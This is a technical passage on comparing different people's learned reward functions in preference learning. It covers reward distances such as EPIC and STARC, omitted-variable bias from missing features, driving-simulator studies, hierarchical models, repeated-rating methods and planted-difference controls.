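Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus for entering a state cancels against the penalty for leaving it at the next step. Over a long run, only the penalty for the starting state remains, and the machine can't change where it starts. For example, a car might gain a point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and lose one for every metre it moves away. Ignoring the discount, every route from the same start to that destination earns the same total bonus.

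Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores these changes, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The calculation first converts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average E is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential shaping adds something to the first term that the average takes away again, so two rewards that differ only by shaping end up with the same standard form. The second stage computes the correlation r between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps, and the distance is

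EPIC distance = √((1 − r) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a measure is strictly a "pseudometric", because two reward functions with different values can have a distance of zero between them.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of nine squares. Two reward functions have a distance of 0 although they look quite different, because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Another two have a distance of 0.27 although they lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. If the machine sometimes slips, one of these rewards makes it accept a small loss of reward and take a detour to stay away from a heavily penalised cliff. Watching the machine only when every move succeeds would not have revealed this difference.

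The regret between the two optimal behaviours is also provably at most a constant times the EPIC distance. The constant can be very large, because it contains the factor 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ is 0.99, and it grows further if the chosen collection of steps rarely includes those that the optimal behaviours take. The bound is therefore mainly useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does. A large distance doesn't imply a large regret. For example, if the machine's actions had no effect on what happened next, the regret would be zero for any two rewards.

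In a maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose a weakness of distance measures such as EPIC. Mirage matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. When they computed the EPIC distance between the two rewards on steps from random movement, it was only 0.017, because random movement rarely reached that spot. On a mixture of random and expert movement, which often got around the maze's wall, the distance rose to 0.397. A machine trained on Mirage did very badly. Two people's rewards could likewise look almost identical if the comparison leaves out the situations in which they differ.

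Later work tried to improve on EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's first stage evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike those in their training data, where their values may be wrong. It introduces a distance called DARD, which takes into account which steps can follow one another. Skalse and colleagues object that DARD can still depend on the rewards of impossible steps. They also criticise EPIC's guarantee because it measures regret relative to the overall size of the reward. A reward can contain large numbers and still give every behaviour nearly the same total, so a loss that looks small by this measure may be most of what a person could gain or lose.

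Skalse and colleagues' own family of distances, STARC, also ignores a third harmless change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to 0 for one and 2 for the other. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all possible behaviours in the same order, and it gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. Their definition of regret is demanding, because it covers any switch to a behaviour that the other reward rates at least as highly, whether or not that behaviour is optimal. In the circle example, the worst such switch loses 28% of the range, compared with 2% when the machine fully optimises the other person's reward.

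In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. But in a simulated robot-arm task, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, the estimate between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate between the true reward and its opposite was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but a fixed cut-off for "close" would have failed. An analyst comparing users this way would first need to know what distance the method gives for two equivalent rewards.

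The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these distances as particularly suitable when a dataset contains true rewards. When two users are compared, neither reward is the true one, but the formulas take only two reward functions as input and treat both the same way.

### Choosing a measure

The appropriate measure depends on what someone wants to know about two people:

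| Question | Measure | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Do they make similar trade-offs between features? | Cosine similarity | The features' scales, and how well the questions separated the features |
| Would their weights favour the same options? | Disagreement rate or Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | The set of comparisons |
| Would one be content with a machine that acts on the other's weights? | Regret, computed separately for each person and divided by that person's range | The situations and the available behaviours |
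| Do their rewards still match when circumstances change? | EPIC or STARC distance | The range of steps included and, for STARC, how the environment responds to actions |

Bıyık and Sadigh's plots of the ten users' weights address the first question. The question of whether an eleventh driver could use the reward those users seem to share is closer to the third. Answering it would require measuring each user's regret under the others' weights, in the kinds of traffic the car will encounter.

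## How a small feature set can hide differences between people

Bıyık and Sadigh's ball-tossing task had as few features as their driving task but still revealed differences between people, so the number of features can't by itself explain the agreement in driving. The choice of features and their formulas could still explain it. Everyone may rank the chosen features the same way, a formula may fix something on which people differ, or the feature they differ on may be missing.

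### Features that everyone ranks the same way

If the features mainly measure things almost everyone wants, such as avoiding crashes and staying on the road, most drivers' weights will have the same signs. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a dissertation that includes Basu and colleagues' driving study, attributes the agreement on speed and closeness to other cars to a general preference for safe and efficient driving.

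The instructions may also have contributed to the agreement between users. In the journal version of the ten-person study, Biyik and colleagues add that they told users their goal in the driving task was safe and efficient driving. Anyone who follows that instruction will favour speed and avoid collisions, whatever they would want from their own car.

Two people's reward weights can have a high cosine similarity just because the weights share the same signs. Suppose a designer defines four driving features so that a higher value is always better, and each person's weight vector points in a random direction, with all directions that have no negative weights equally likely. The cosine similarity between two people's weights then averages about 0.72, compared with 0 if negative weights were allowed. A similarity of 0.72 between two drivers may therefore show only that both prefer good driving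 to bad.

This agreement is real but limited. The users do want the same things from these features, but they may still differ on how much speed to give up for a larger gap. Their weights can show this difference if the users are asked to choose between the two. However, questions about these features can't reveal a preference for something the features don't measure.

### Formulas that fix the ideal

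In their driving study, Katz and colleagues gave the program this speed feature:

−(v − 1)²

Here v is the car's speed, and 1 is the maximum. The feature is highest at v = 1, so the ideal speed is 1 for any positive weight. A larger weight makes it more important to be close to that speed but doesn't change the ideal.

Suppose someone's ideal speed is 0.8. They choose 0.8 over 1, even though the speed feature is −0.04 at 0.8 and 0 at 1. A negative weight would predict this choice, but it would also wrongly predict that they prefer 0.3 to 0.8. Their choices between speeds below 0.8 raise the learned weight, and their choices between speeds above 0.8 lower it. The result is a smaller weight than for someone whose ideal is 1, so a person with a firm preference for 0.8 looks like someone who cares less about speed.

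Sadigh's speed feature has the same form, with the speed limit as the ideal, so it can also hide differences between people. If one person likes to drive 10% below the limit and another 10% above it, the feature gives both speeds the same score. They will get the same weight if the questions cover speeds above and below the limit evenly.

A little algebra shows what the feature set lacks. If a person's ideal speed is c and they care about it with strength a, then

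−a(v − c)² = −a(v − 1)² − 2a(1 − c)v + a constant

The constant doesn't affect any choice. The middle term is a weight on speed, v, so adding v as a separate feature would let the program learn each person's ideal speed. The best speed is 1 + b/(2a), where a is the weight on −(v − 1)² and b is the weight on v. For a = 1 and b = −0.4, the best speed is 0.8.

Using plain speed alone would hide other differences. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* describes a speed feature that increases with the car's speed. A positive weight on it favours the highest possible speed and a negative weight the lowest, so a moderate speed can be best only if another feature offsets the effect of speed.

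In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues had ten people teach a robot arm to hit a mini-golf ball towards eight targets. Each person first gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9, so the researchers knew what that person wanted. The reward had two features, the speed and the angle of the shot. A linear reward in these features is always highest near a corner of the range of possible shots, so it can never rank a target in the middle highest. Since there are only four corners, a linear reward can easily give people with different favourite targets the same best shot.

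The researchers compared the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes similar shots have similar rewards but doesn't assume the reward rises steadily with speed or angle. They used each method to select 15 questions per person. The linear reward then predicted 62% of people's answers to test questions, compared with 74% for the Gaussian process. People rated the robot's final shot 3.4 out of 9 with the linear reward and 6.9 with the Gaussian process.

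The accuracy figures are rough because each person answered only five test questions. The choice of questions also mattered, since the same Gaussian process predicted only 62% of the answers when its 15 questions were chosen at random. The low ratings for the linear reward's shots are stronger evidence that its form was too restrictive. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a linear reward could also represent these preferences if it had more features, such as the distance to each target.

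Another remedy is to learn each person's ideal value for every feature along with the weights. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared this with a model that could represent only a preference for more or less of each feature. Both were tested on a simulated pizza-topping task with an artificial teacher that had its own ideal values. When the teacher answered only comparisons, the model with ideal values scored 0.84 for similarity to the teacher's ideal pizza, against 0.76 for the simpler model. When the program could also ask for demonstrations, corrections and ratings, the simpler model scored slightly higher, at 0.95 against 0.93.

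Callaghan also tested both models on 11 people. The models did about equally well on pizzas, but the one with ideal values did better at landing a simulated spacecraft. However, Callaghan measured similarity in that model's own feature space, which may have favoured it. The pizza results are also weak evidence about natural differences in taste, because he told each participant which arrangement to teach.

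### When the feature is missing

Bıyık and Sadigh's lane feature, the distance to the closest lane, cannot represent a preference for the left or right lane, because the centres of both get the same score. Other researchers have treated lane choice as something drivers may differ on. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) reports a driving study in which participants were asked for their preferred lane before the experiment. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* uses seven features, including one for being in the right lane.

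To see what happens to the other weights when a feature is missing, suppose a user compares pairs of drives and reports on a slider how much better one is than the other. Let x be the differences in the included features and z the difference in the omitted one, all averaging zero. If the user's true weights are w on the included features and u on the omitted one, the answers are

y = w·x + uz

A least-squares fit uses only x. It chooses the weights b that make the average of (y − b·x)² as small as possible. At the minimum, the remaining error has no correlation with any included feature:

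E[x(y − b·x)] = 0

Let Σ_xx be the covariance matrix of the included features and Σ_xz their covariances with the omitted one. Substituting the formula for y gives Σ_xx w + Σ_xz u − Σ_xx b = 0, and therefore

b = w + Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xz u

The apparent weights b equal the true weights plus a term that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. This term is the part of the omitted feature that the included features can predict, multiplied by the user's weight on the omitted feature. If the omitted feature is unrelated to the included ones, the term is zero and the user's taste for that feature does not affect the apparent weights.

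Suppose drives differ in safety, speed and whether the car ends up ahead of the other car. One user likes being ahead and has true weights of (0.8, 0.6, 1), while another likes staying behind and has true weights of (0.8, 0.6, −1). The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0, because their dot product is 0.64 + 0.36 − 1 = 0.

Suppose the program has features only for safety and speed. If the three feature differences are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, both users get apparent weights of (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between these weights is 1, although the users would disagree on half of all comparisons. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the estimates already match the formula exactly.

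The difference does affect the accuracy of the predictions. In this example, safety and speed together contribute as much to the variation in each user's reward as being ahead does, so the correlation between the full reward and the part that the program can represent is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The formula for the disagreement rate gives arccos(0.71)/π, which means that the full reward and this part rank 25% of pairs differently. The program therefore predicts about 75% of each user's choices, even if the user never makes a mistake. It would predict about 85% if the weight on being ahead were half as large, and about 65% if it were twice as large.

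However, low accuracy doesn't prove that a feature is missing. A person who cares only about safety and speed but answers somewhat randomly could also be predictable only 75% of the time. Asking the same questions again would help distinguish the two cases, because a person with a hidden preference would repeat their answers and an erratic person often wouldn't.

The same problem affects estimates of the rationality coefficient β. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* estimated β by first learning each pilot user's weights and then measuring how well those weights explained the user's answers. A consistent preference for anything outside the seven features would lower the estimate and make a careful user look careless. The paper's follow-up question, about which feature mattered most, might have revealed such a preference, but it offered only features already in the reward. Users with another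 reason had to pick one of these or skip the question.

The derivation uses slider answers, but the result also holds for choices between two options. If feature differences are normally distributed, an independent omitted feature acts like random error in the choices, shortening the apparent weight vector without changing its direction.

If the omitted feature is correlated with an included one, part of the difference between users becomes visible, but in the included feature's weight. Suppose being ahead has a correlation of 0.5 with speed. The formula then adds 0.5 to the first user's weight on speed and subtracts 0.5 from the second's. Their apparent weights are (0.8, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.68. The two users seem to disagree about speed, although they value it equally. Something similar probably happened in the ball-tossing task, where a preference for one basket had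 to appear in the weight of another feature.

An omitted feature that people value equally can have the opposite effect. The hurried driver has weights of (1, 0) on speed and gap, and the cautious driver has weights of (0, 1). Suppose both also give a weight of 3 to an omitted feature that has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others, while speed and gap are independent. Their apparent weights are then (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), with a cosine of 0.88. The drivers appear to agree on how to trade speed against gap because they both value the omitted feature.

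### Fifteen drivers and a learned feature

Katz and colleagues tried to let the program find what its designers had left out. They used the driving simulator from the earlier studies and recruited 15 people with driving licences. In every question, another car moved from the right lane to the middle one, and participants chose which of two paths their own car should follow. The reward had four hand-coded features:

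| Feature | Formula or description | What no weight on it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | Depends on the distance to the nearest of three lane centres | A preferred lane |
| Keeping speed | −(v − 1)² | An ideal speed below the maximum |
| Heading | sin θ, highest when the car points straight down the road | A preference for turning left or right |
| Avoiding collisions | −exp[−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)], where Δx and Δy are the sideways and lengthwise distances to the other car | A preference for being ahead or behind |

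The researchers designed these features so that higher values were better, and they didn't allow negative weights. (The printed formula for the lane feature increases with distance from the lane centre, so it is probably missing a minus sign.) Excluding negative weights made the search easier, but it also guaranteed that no two users could have weights pointing in opposite directions.

Each participant answered 100 questions. For each question, the program picked two sets of weights that were far apart but both likely given the participant's earlier answers, and showed the best path it could find for each set. The researchers used this method because choosing questions purely for information gain had produced unrealistic options, such as a car that repeatedly crashed and one that left the road and drove backwards. All participants then answered the same 75 additional questions, which the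 researchers kept for testing.

For each user, the researchers then trained a small neural network to supply a fifth feature. Its inputs were the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. They trained the network on the first 70 of the user's 100 answers, adjusting the weights on all five features during training. They repeated this 40 times per user and kept the five networks that best predicted the remaining 30 answers. Adding more than one learned feature gave redundant features and little improvement.

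The fifth feature improved accuracy on the 75 test questions for every user except user 3. The gains ranged from 2% to 21%, though the paper doesn't state whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Gains tended to be smallest for users whose answers the first four features already predicted well, and user 3 had started with the highest accuracy.

Katz and colleagues also compared each user's best path out of 10,000 candidates. With only the hand-coded features, the paths were almost identical, as in Sadigh and colleagues' study, except for user 13, who had often chosen paths that went backwards and whose best path began that way. With the learned feature, the paths varied. Katz and colleagues conclude that adding this feature makes it easier to predict users' choices and to tell their preferences apart.

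User 1's network gives an idea of what the extra feature contained. It favoured driving straight ahead, staying on the road and keeping away from the other car, all of which the hand-coded features already covered in some form. It also favoured the area just to the left of the other car. It couldn't distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because its only input about the other car was the distance between them. When the researchers added an input that depended on the cars' relative position and speed, the new network favoured being ahead. The effect of the added input varied between users, so they may have differed in their preference for being ahead, but the study didn't measure how much.

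### Whether the learned features are personal

The study gives good evidence that the four features missed something. If the extra feature had been useless and the users' results were independent, at least 14 of the 15 users would have improved by chance in only about one in 2,000 studies. Picking the best five networks cannot explain the gains, because the researchers picked them without using the test questions. Individual gains are less certain. If the smallest was 2 percentage points, it amounts to one or two questions out of 75.

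Separate models can improve predictions for every user even when the users all want the same thing. Suppose every driver wants to go at 0.8 of the maximum speed. The four features would predict all of them badly, and a separate network for each driver would correct the error. Some of the improvement in the study may have come from correcting shared errors like this, since most of the learned features included some notion of speed, heading and collision avoidance.

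Part of the variety in best paths may be noise rather than evidence of personal taste. Each network had about 600 adjustable numbers and only 70 answers to learn from. Training started from random values, so two networks trained on the same person's answers could prefer different paths. Participants also answered different questions, so networks for two people with the same tastes could have learned different things.

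Looking for the best path among 10,000 makes these errors more visible. If a network overrates an unusual path, that path may come out on top even if the network ranks most others correctly. This probably happened with user 3. Under the four features, this user's answers were the most predictable in the study, and their best path was similar to the other users'. After the researchers added the learned feature, accuracy didn't improve, and user 3 became the only user whose best path wasn't safe. The added feature made the best paths more varied across users but showed nothing about what user 3 wanted.

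The individual learned features are also hard to interpret. Some networks favoured turning right when the speed and position were held at particular values, but a high weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Two users' learned features can therefore look different even when their complete rewards are similar.

The data could have answered some of these questions. Each user had five networks, so comparing the best paths from one user's networks would have shown how much the paths varied because of training alone. The researchers could also have run a form of the other-user test by using one user's learned feature to predict another's answers. If other users' features had worked as well as a person's own, the networks would have learned something that drivers share. The 75 common questions suited this test well because everyone had answered them.

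### A common feature with personal weights

Katz and colleagues left for future work a single feature, learned from all users' answers, that would improve predictions for everyone. Giving each user a personal weight on this feature would help to separate the possible explanations for the gains. The network would train on 1,050 answers from the 15 users instead of 70 from one, and each user's personal part would be one number instead of about 600, which would make it comparable between users.

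If accuracy rose about as much as it did with separate networks and everyone had a similar weight on the common feature, the four features would have left out something that all the drivers wanted, and users' weights would still agree under the better feature set. If accuracy rose and the weights on the common feature differed clearly, that feature would capture something on which people differ. In the example of the two drivers, the program would learn weights of 1 and −1 on being ahead. The cosine between the drivers' weights would fall from 1 to 0, and the program's predictions would become fully accurate if the drivers never made mistakes.

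If separate networks still predicted new answers better than the common feature, people might differ in several ways that a single feature can't capture. The next step would be to add a second common feature before concluding that each person needs a separate network.

To show this difference, the weights on the common feature would have to be allowed to go negative. The study does not allow negative weights, so the driver who likes staying behind would get a weight of 0 on being ahead and would seem indifferent to it. Separate networks avoid this problem because each can learn a feature that is high when its own user is satisfied.

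The program would also have to learn the feature and the personal weights together. If it gave everyone the same weight during training, a feature for being ahead would improve predictions for one driver and worsen them equally for the other, so the network would learn only features on which most people agree. Adding personal weights afterwards could not recover the difference. The same can happen when a language model supplies the features, even though it supplies far more than four.

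## Testing whether the agreement is real

Even when the features cover everything people care about, the learned weights can make users' tastes look more or less alike than they are. These errors come from how researchers choose the questions, instruct the participants and fit the weights. Researchers can check for these errors, but they have to plan some of the checks before the study because those checks require extra answers from participants.

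### What makes users look more alike

If all users share the same starting distribution, or prior, it pulls their estimates towards the same centre. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and a user's answers alone give an estimate x with noise variance s². The combined estimate is

m + B(x − m), where B = v / (v + s²)

If v and s² are equal, B is one half, and every user's estimate is half as far from m as their answers alone would put it. The variance between users' estimates then falls to a quarter, because variance is an average of squared distances. Sadigh's driving study and the one by Basu and colleagues each started all participants from the same non-uniform prior.

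Even a uniform prior can make users seem to agree more than they do, because it pulls all their estimated weights towards the same centre. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a robot that makes recommendations and learns how much its human partner cares about health relative to time, with two weights that add up to 1. In one experiment the robot started from an average distribution computed from earlier data, and in another from a uniform one. If the health weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a uniform prior starts every user's estimate at 0.5. Biyik and colleagues used a uniform prior over a ball, which distorts a comparison of directions less because its centre is zero, so it shortens everyone's weight vectors without favouring any direction. Fitting the weights again with a different prior shows how much of the agreement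 depends on the prior.

Restricting the sign of the weights, as Katz and colleagues did, also makes users look more alike, because a feature can't then have a positive weight for one user and a negative weight for another.

Instructions can have the same effect. Biyik and colleagues gave users the goal of safe and efficient driving, but in the ball-tossing task they told the same users they could choose either basket. The instructions, rather than the tasks or the features, may therefore explain part of the contrast between the two results.

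Finally, the questions may never reveal how users' weights differ. If every question offers a choice between a crash and a crash-free drive, everyone picks the crash-free drive, whether they care about safety a little more than speed or ten times more.

### What makes users look more different

With few answers per person, random error alone makes people look different. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a user's past articles help a language model sort news into categories, by replacing each user's history with another user's and recording the change in accuracy. In the larger model tested, a tenth of the 323 users accounted for 51% of the total effect. Almost the same inequality would be expected if the effect were the same for everyone, because each user had only about five test items. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all users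 have equal shares and close to 1 when one user has everything, was 0.761 in the real data and 0.758 in the equal-effect calculation. The 51% figure is therefore weak evidence that some users have a much more distinctive history than others.

People may also misread the options, like the driver who mistook some collisions for near-misses. When they compare written answers, they may misunderstand the question too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of annotators who have to pick the more "helpful" answer, where one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such disagreement calls for a clearer question, whereas a real difference in values may justify personalisation.

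Adaptive questioning can create another problem because it gives each user different questions. This does no harm if the reward model is complete, but if a feature is missing, omitted-variable bias can differ between users with identical tastes. Suppose two drivers both have the earlier example's weights of (0.8, 0.6, 1) on safety, speed and being ahead, and the program does not measure being ahead. If being ahead has a correlation of 0.5 with speed in one driver's questions and −0.5 in the other's, the cosine between their apparent weights is only 0.68. Giving everyone the same questions removes this source of disagreement.

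### How much of the spread is noise

Suppose researchers estimate one weight for each of many users, without a prior that pulls the estimates together. The variance they see between users has two parts:

observed spread = τ² + σ²/n

Here τ² is the variance of people's true weights, σ² is the noise variance from a single answer, and n is the number of answers per person. With τ² = 0.04, σ² = 4 and n = 150, the noise variance is 4/150, or about 0.027. The observed variance is about 0.067, of which 40% is noise. With 15 answers per person, the noise share would be 87%.

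Under the logistic choice model, an answer to a question with feature difference Δ, where the person picks A with probability p, adds Δ²p(1 − p) to the information about the weight, and σ² is the reciprocal of that amount. For Δ = 1 and an evenly balanced question, the information is one quarter, so n such answers leave a variance of 4/n. If the question is so easy that the person picks A 95% of the time, σ² rises from 4 to about 21. Easy questions therefore produce mostly identical answers but imprecise estimates of the weights.

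A strong prior causes the opposite error, making users look more alike than they are. If it halves every estimate's distance from the common mean, the observed spread in the example falls from 0.067 to 0.017, when the true value is 0.04. Plotting the spread after 50, 100 and 150 answers helps to show which error dominates. As answers accumulate, the spread tends to shrink if it is mostly noise and to grow if the prior was pulling the estimates towards the mean.

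Subtracting the noise from the observed spread gives an estimate of τ², but with few users the estimate is imprecise. If the weights and the noise follow normal distributions, the observed spread would fall between 0.02 and 0.14 in 95% of ten-person studies of this population. After subtraction, the estimate of τ² could be anything from zero to 0.11. Ten people, the usual number in the driving studies, are too few to establish how much drivers differ, even if each answers 150 questions.

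### Estimating the real spread with a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates τ² directly from the answers. It treats each user's weights as a draw from a population distribution, usually a normal one with mean w̄ and a variance τ² for each weight. For any candidate values of w̄ and τ², the program computes how probable a user's whole set of answers is, averaging over all the weights that user might have:

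L_u = ∫ [∏ᵢ P(answer i | w)] p(w | w̄, τ²) dw

It multiplies these probabilities across users and finds the values of w̄ and τ² that maximise the product. Researchers who study consumer and travel choices call this a mixed logit model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same form for language models, with linear reward weights drawn from an unknown population distribution and logistic choices between two answers. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) also splits each weight into a population term and a normally distributed personal term, and uses the variance of the personal terms to measure how much people differ.

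The model can separate taste from noise because each person answers several questions. Suppose half of all answers to one type of question favour the faster drive. Either everyone is indifferent, or half the people always want the faster drive and the other half never do. A person's answers to two such questions would match 50% of the time if everyone is indifferent, and every time if people are divided.

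An estimate of τ² near zero with a narrow interval around it is evidence that people agree on that weight. An interval clearly above zero means they differ. If the interval runs from zero to a large value, the question remains open, however close the individual estimates look. Researchers should report τ² itself rather than the spread of the partially pooled weights. Even a prior with exactly the right variance shrinks the estimates in the example by a factor of 0.6, which leaves a spread of 0.024 instead of 0.04.

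The model also gives a better population average than a single reward fitted to everyone's answers. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), fitting one utility function while ignoring differences between users biases the result. For example, suppose half the users have a weight of 3 on a feature and half have a weight of 0, so the average is 1.5. When two options differ by 1 on that feature, the two groups pick the higher option 95% and 50% of the time, or about 73% overall. A single logistic model matches 73% with a weight of about 0.98. It would therefore understate weights on which people differ, relative to weights on which they agree.

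### Repeating questions and splitting answers

Researchers can measure noise with fewer assumptions by asking the same people the same questions again some days later. They then compare how often a person gives the same answer twice with how often two people give the same answer. People have stable differences if they agree with themselves much more often than with each other. If the two rates are about equal, the questions have revealed no personal taste.

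The rate at which users agree with each other and the rate at which they repeat their own choices are each easy to misread alone. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of language-model answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If a person independently picks their usual favourite with probability p on each occasion, the chance that two choices match is p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. Two people with identical tastes and this much randomness would also match only 68% of the time, so a 68% match between users could mean that their tastes are identical.

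If people answer the same question differently each time, there may be no preference to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers on several issues. But consistent answers can still reflect a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer very consistently.

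A cheaper version splits each user's existing answers into two random halves and fits weights to each half separately. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, only real differences make a user who is above average in one half tend to be above average in the other. In the running example, each half has 75 answers, and the correlation between halves across users is

r = 0.04 / (0.04 + 4/75) ≈ 0.43

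The standard correction for halving the data, 2r/(1 + r), gives 0.60, so 60% of the full spread between users is real. A correlation near zero between the halves would mean that the visible differences between users are mostly noise. It's also worth comparing early answers with late ones, because random halves don't show whether someone got tired or changed their mind.

### How a study of faces separated shared from private taste

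Psychologists have used repeated ratings to settle a similar dispute about beauty. Many researchers had concluded that people largely agree on which faces are attractive, because a group's average ratings are very reliable. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, objected that averaging hides disagreement. If 80 judges' ratings correlate at only 0.10 with each other, their average still has a reliability of 0.90. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, for example, the average beauty ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while individuals' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.40 on average. Comparing two halves of a group therefore can't replace comparing two halves of each person's answers.

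In Hönekopp's first experiment, 31 people rated 77 photographed faces on a seven-point scale and rated them all again a week later, in a new random order. He divided the variance of the ratings into parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between faces | 34.0% | Shared taste |
| A judge's consistent departures from the average on particular faces | 32.7% | Private taste |
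| Differences between judges' average ratings | 12.6% | Private taste or a different use of the scale |
| Error | 18.2% | Noise |

Small effects of the session make up the rest. With a single session, Hönekopp could not have separated private taste from error, because a judge's unusual rating of a face might have been a mistake. Private taste made up 32.7/(32.7 + 34.0), or 49%, of the stable variation in which faces people preferred. Counting the judges' different averages as taste raises the figure to 57%. The correlation between two judges was about 0.40, which can be called high or low only by comparison with judges' correlation with themselves, which was 0.74.

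The result depended heavily on which faces people rated. In a reanalysis of his three experiments, Hönekopp separated the faces with middling average ratings from those with very high or very low ones. The private share was 84% for the middling faces and 35% for the extreme ones. Private variance was similar in the two groups, at 0.64 and 0.68, but shared variance was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the extreme ones. Driving questions that mix crashes with sensible drives resemble the extreme faces. They can make agreement look overwhelming without reducing the differences between people.

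Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to measure the effect of instructions. They asked 95 women to rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings, twice. Half the women were told to follow their own taste and half to judge what others would like. The private share was 36% for faces and 74% for paintings when the women followed their own taste, and 27% and 68% when they judged what others would like. Leder and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. An instruction to drive safely and efficiently also gives participants a common standard to apply, though it doesn't ask them to judge what others would like.

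### Predicting one user's choices from another's weights

The other-user test measures whether differences between users' weights help predict choices. Researchers hold out some of each user's answers and fit personal and shared weights to the rest. They then predict each user's held-out answers separately with that user's own weights, another user's weights and the shared weights.

| Held-out accuracy | Likely meaning |
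|---|---|
| Own weights beat both alternatives | Users differ, and the personal weights are precise enough to be useful |
| Own weights beat another user's but not the shared ones | Users differ, but noise in the personal weights cancels the benefit |
| All three are about equal | Users agree, or the method cannot detect how they differ |
| Shared weights beat both, which are about equal | The personal weights are mostly noise, and the test reveals little about taste |

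Many studies run only part of the test. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares a reward learned from each driver's recorded highway driving with a general one learned from 150 trajectories of 20 vehicles. On held-out scenes, the personal rewards matched the drivers' behaviour better on average. That is evidence for individual differences, but the personal rewards may also reflect the traffic around each vehicle. Applying one driver's reward to another driver in similar traffic would have helped to separate individual differences from the effects of traffic.

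Another user's data can perform worse simply because they come from different situations. Romanova and colleagues found that replacing a user's history with a random user's reduced accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. A similar user's history reduced it by 3.6 points, and an artificial history, assembled from other people's articles to match the categories and content of the original, reduced it by 0.9 points. Most of the apparent benefit of using a person's own history therefore came from its topics. For users absent from training, their own history was 0.65 points better than a similar user's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A driving study should likewise swap weights between people who answered questions about the same kinds of traffic.

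Researchers comparing personalised weights with shared ones should also fit the shared reward separately, not just set the personal deviations to zero after fitting. A model that has learned to rely on personal information does badly when that information is missing. Romanova and colleagues' model scored 4.8 points higher with the user's history than with the history hidden at test time, but only 2.3 points higher than a separate model trained without any history.

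### Planting a difference to see whether the method finds it

If all three sets of weights predict equally well, or τ² comes out near zero, the study has a null result. This may mean that users agree, but the result would look the same if the questions were too easy, there were too few answers, or the model could not represent the differences between users. A positive control helps to distinguish these explanations. Researchers add known differences to the data, run the same analysis with the same number of answers, and check whether they can detect those differences.

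*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* describes two such controls. One used 60 invented users, each with likes and dislikes among ten qualities of a written answer. All users judged the same pool of answers. If each had judged answers written to suit them, a single shared reward could have scored well by recognising which answers were made to please someone. For 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, at least two users preferred different answers. In one run, a shared reward predicted 52% of held-out choices and a user's own reward predicted 91%, so the method could detect differences of this kind.

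The same control showed that requiring non-negative weights can hide individual differences, even in data with many of them. With a single learned feature, LoRe, an earlier method with this requirement, predicted 51% of the choices, no better than guessing, while the method with unrestricted signs predicted 89%.

Invented users may be easier to tell apart than real ones, so the researchers also planted a difference in PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between language-model answers. They removed any existing preference along one direction in the answers' numerical representation, divided the users into two groups and gave the groups opposite preferences along that direction. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, so there was enough data per user to detect a difference of that size and kind. The researchers note that weaker preferences, or ones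 that take a different form, could still go undetected.

A useful control therefore includes differences as small as those that would matter in practice. In the example with τ² = 0.04 and 150 answers per person, a ten-person study that tests at the 5% level whether the spread exceeds the noise would miss the real differences about a third of the time. Researchers can find such limits beforehand by simulating users and reducing the planted difference until the method no longer detects it.

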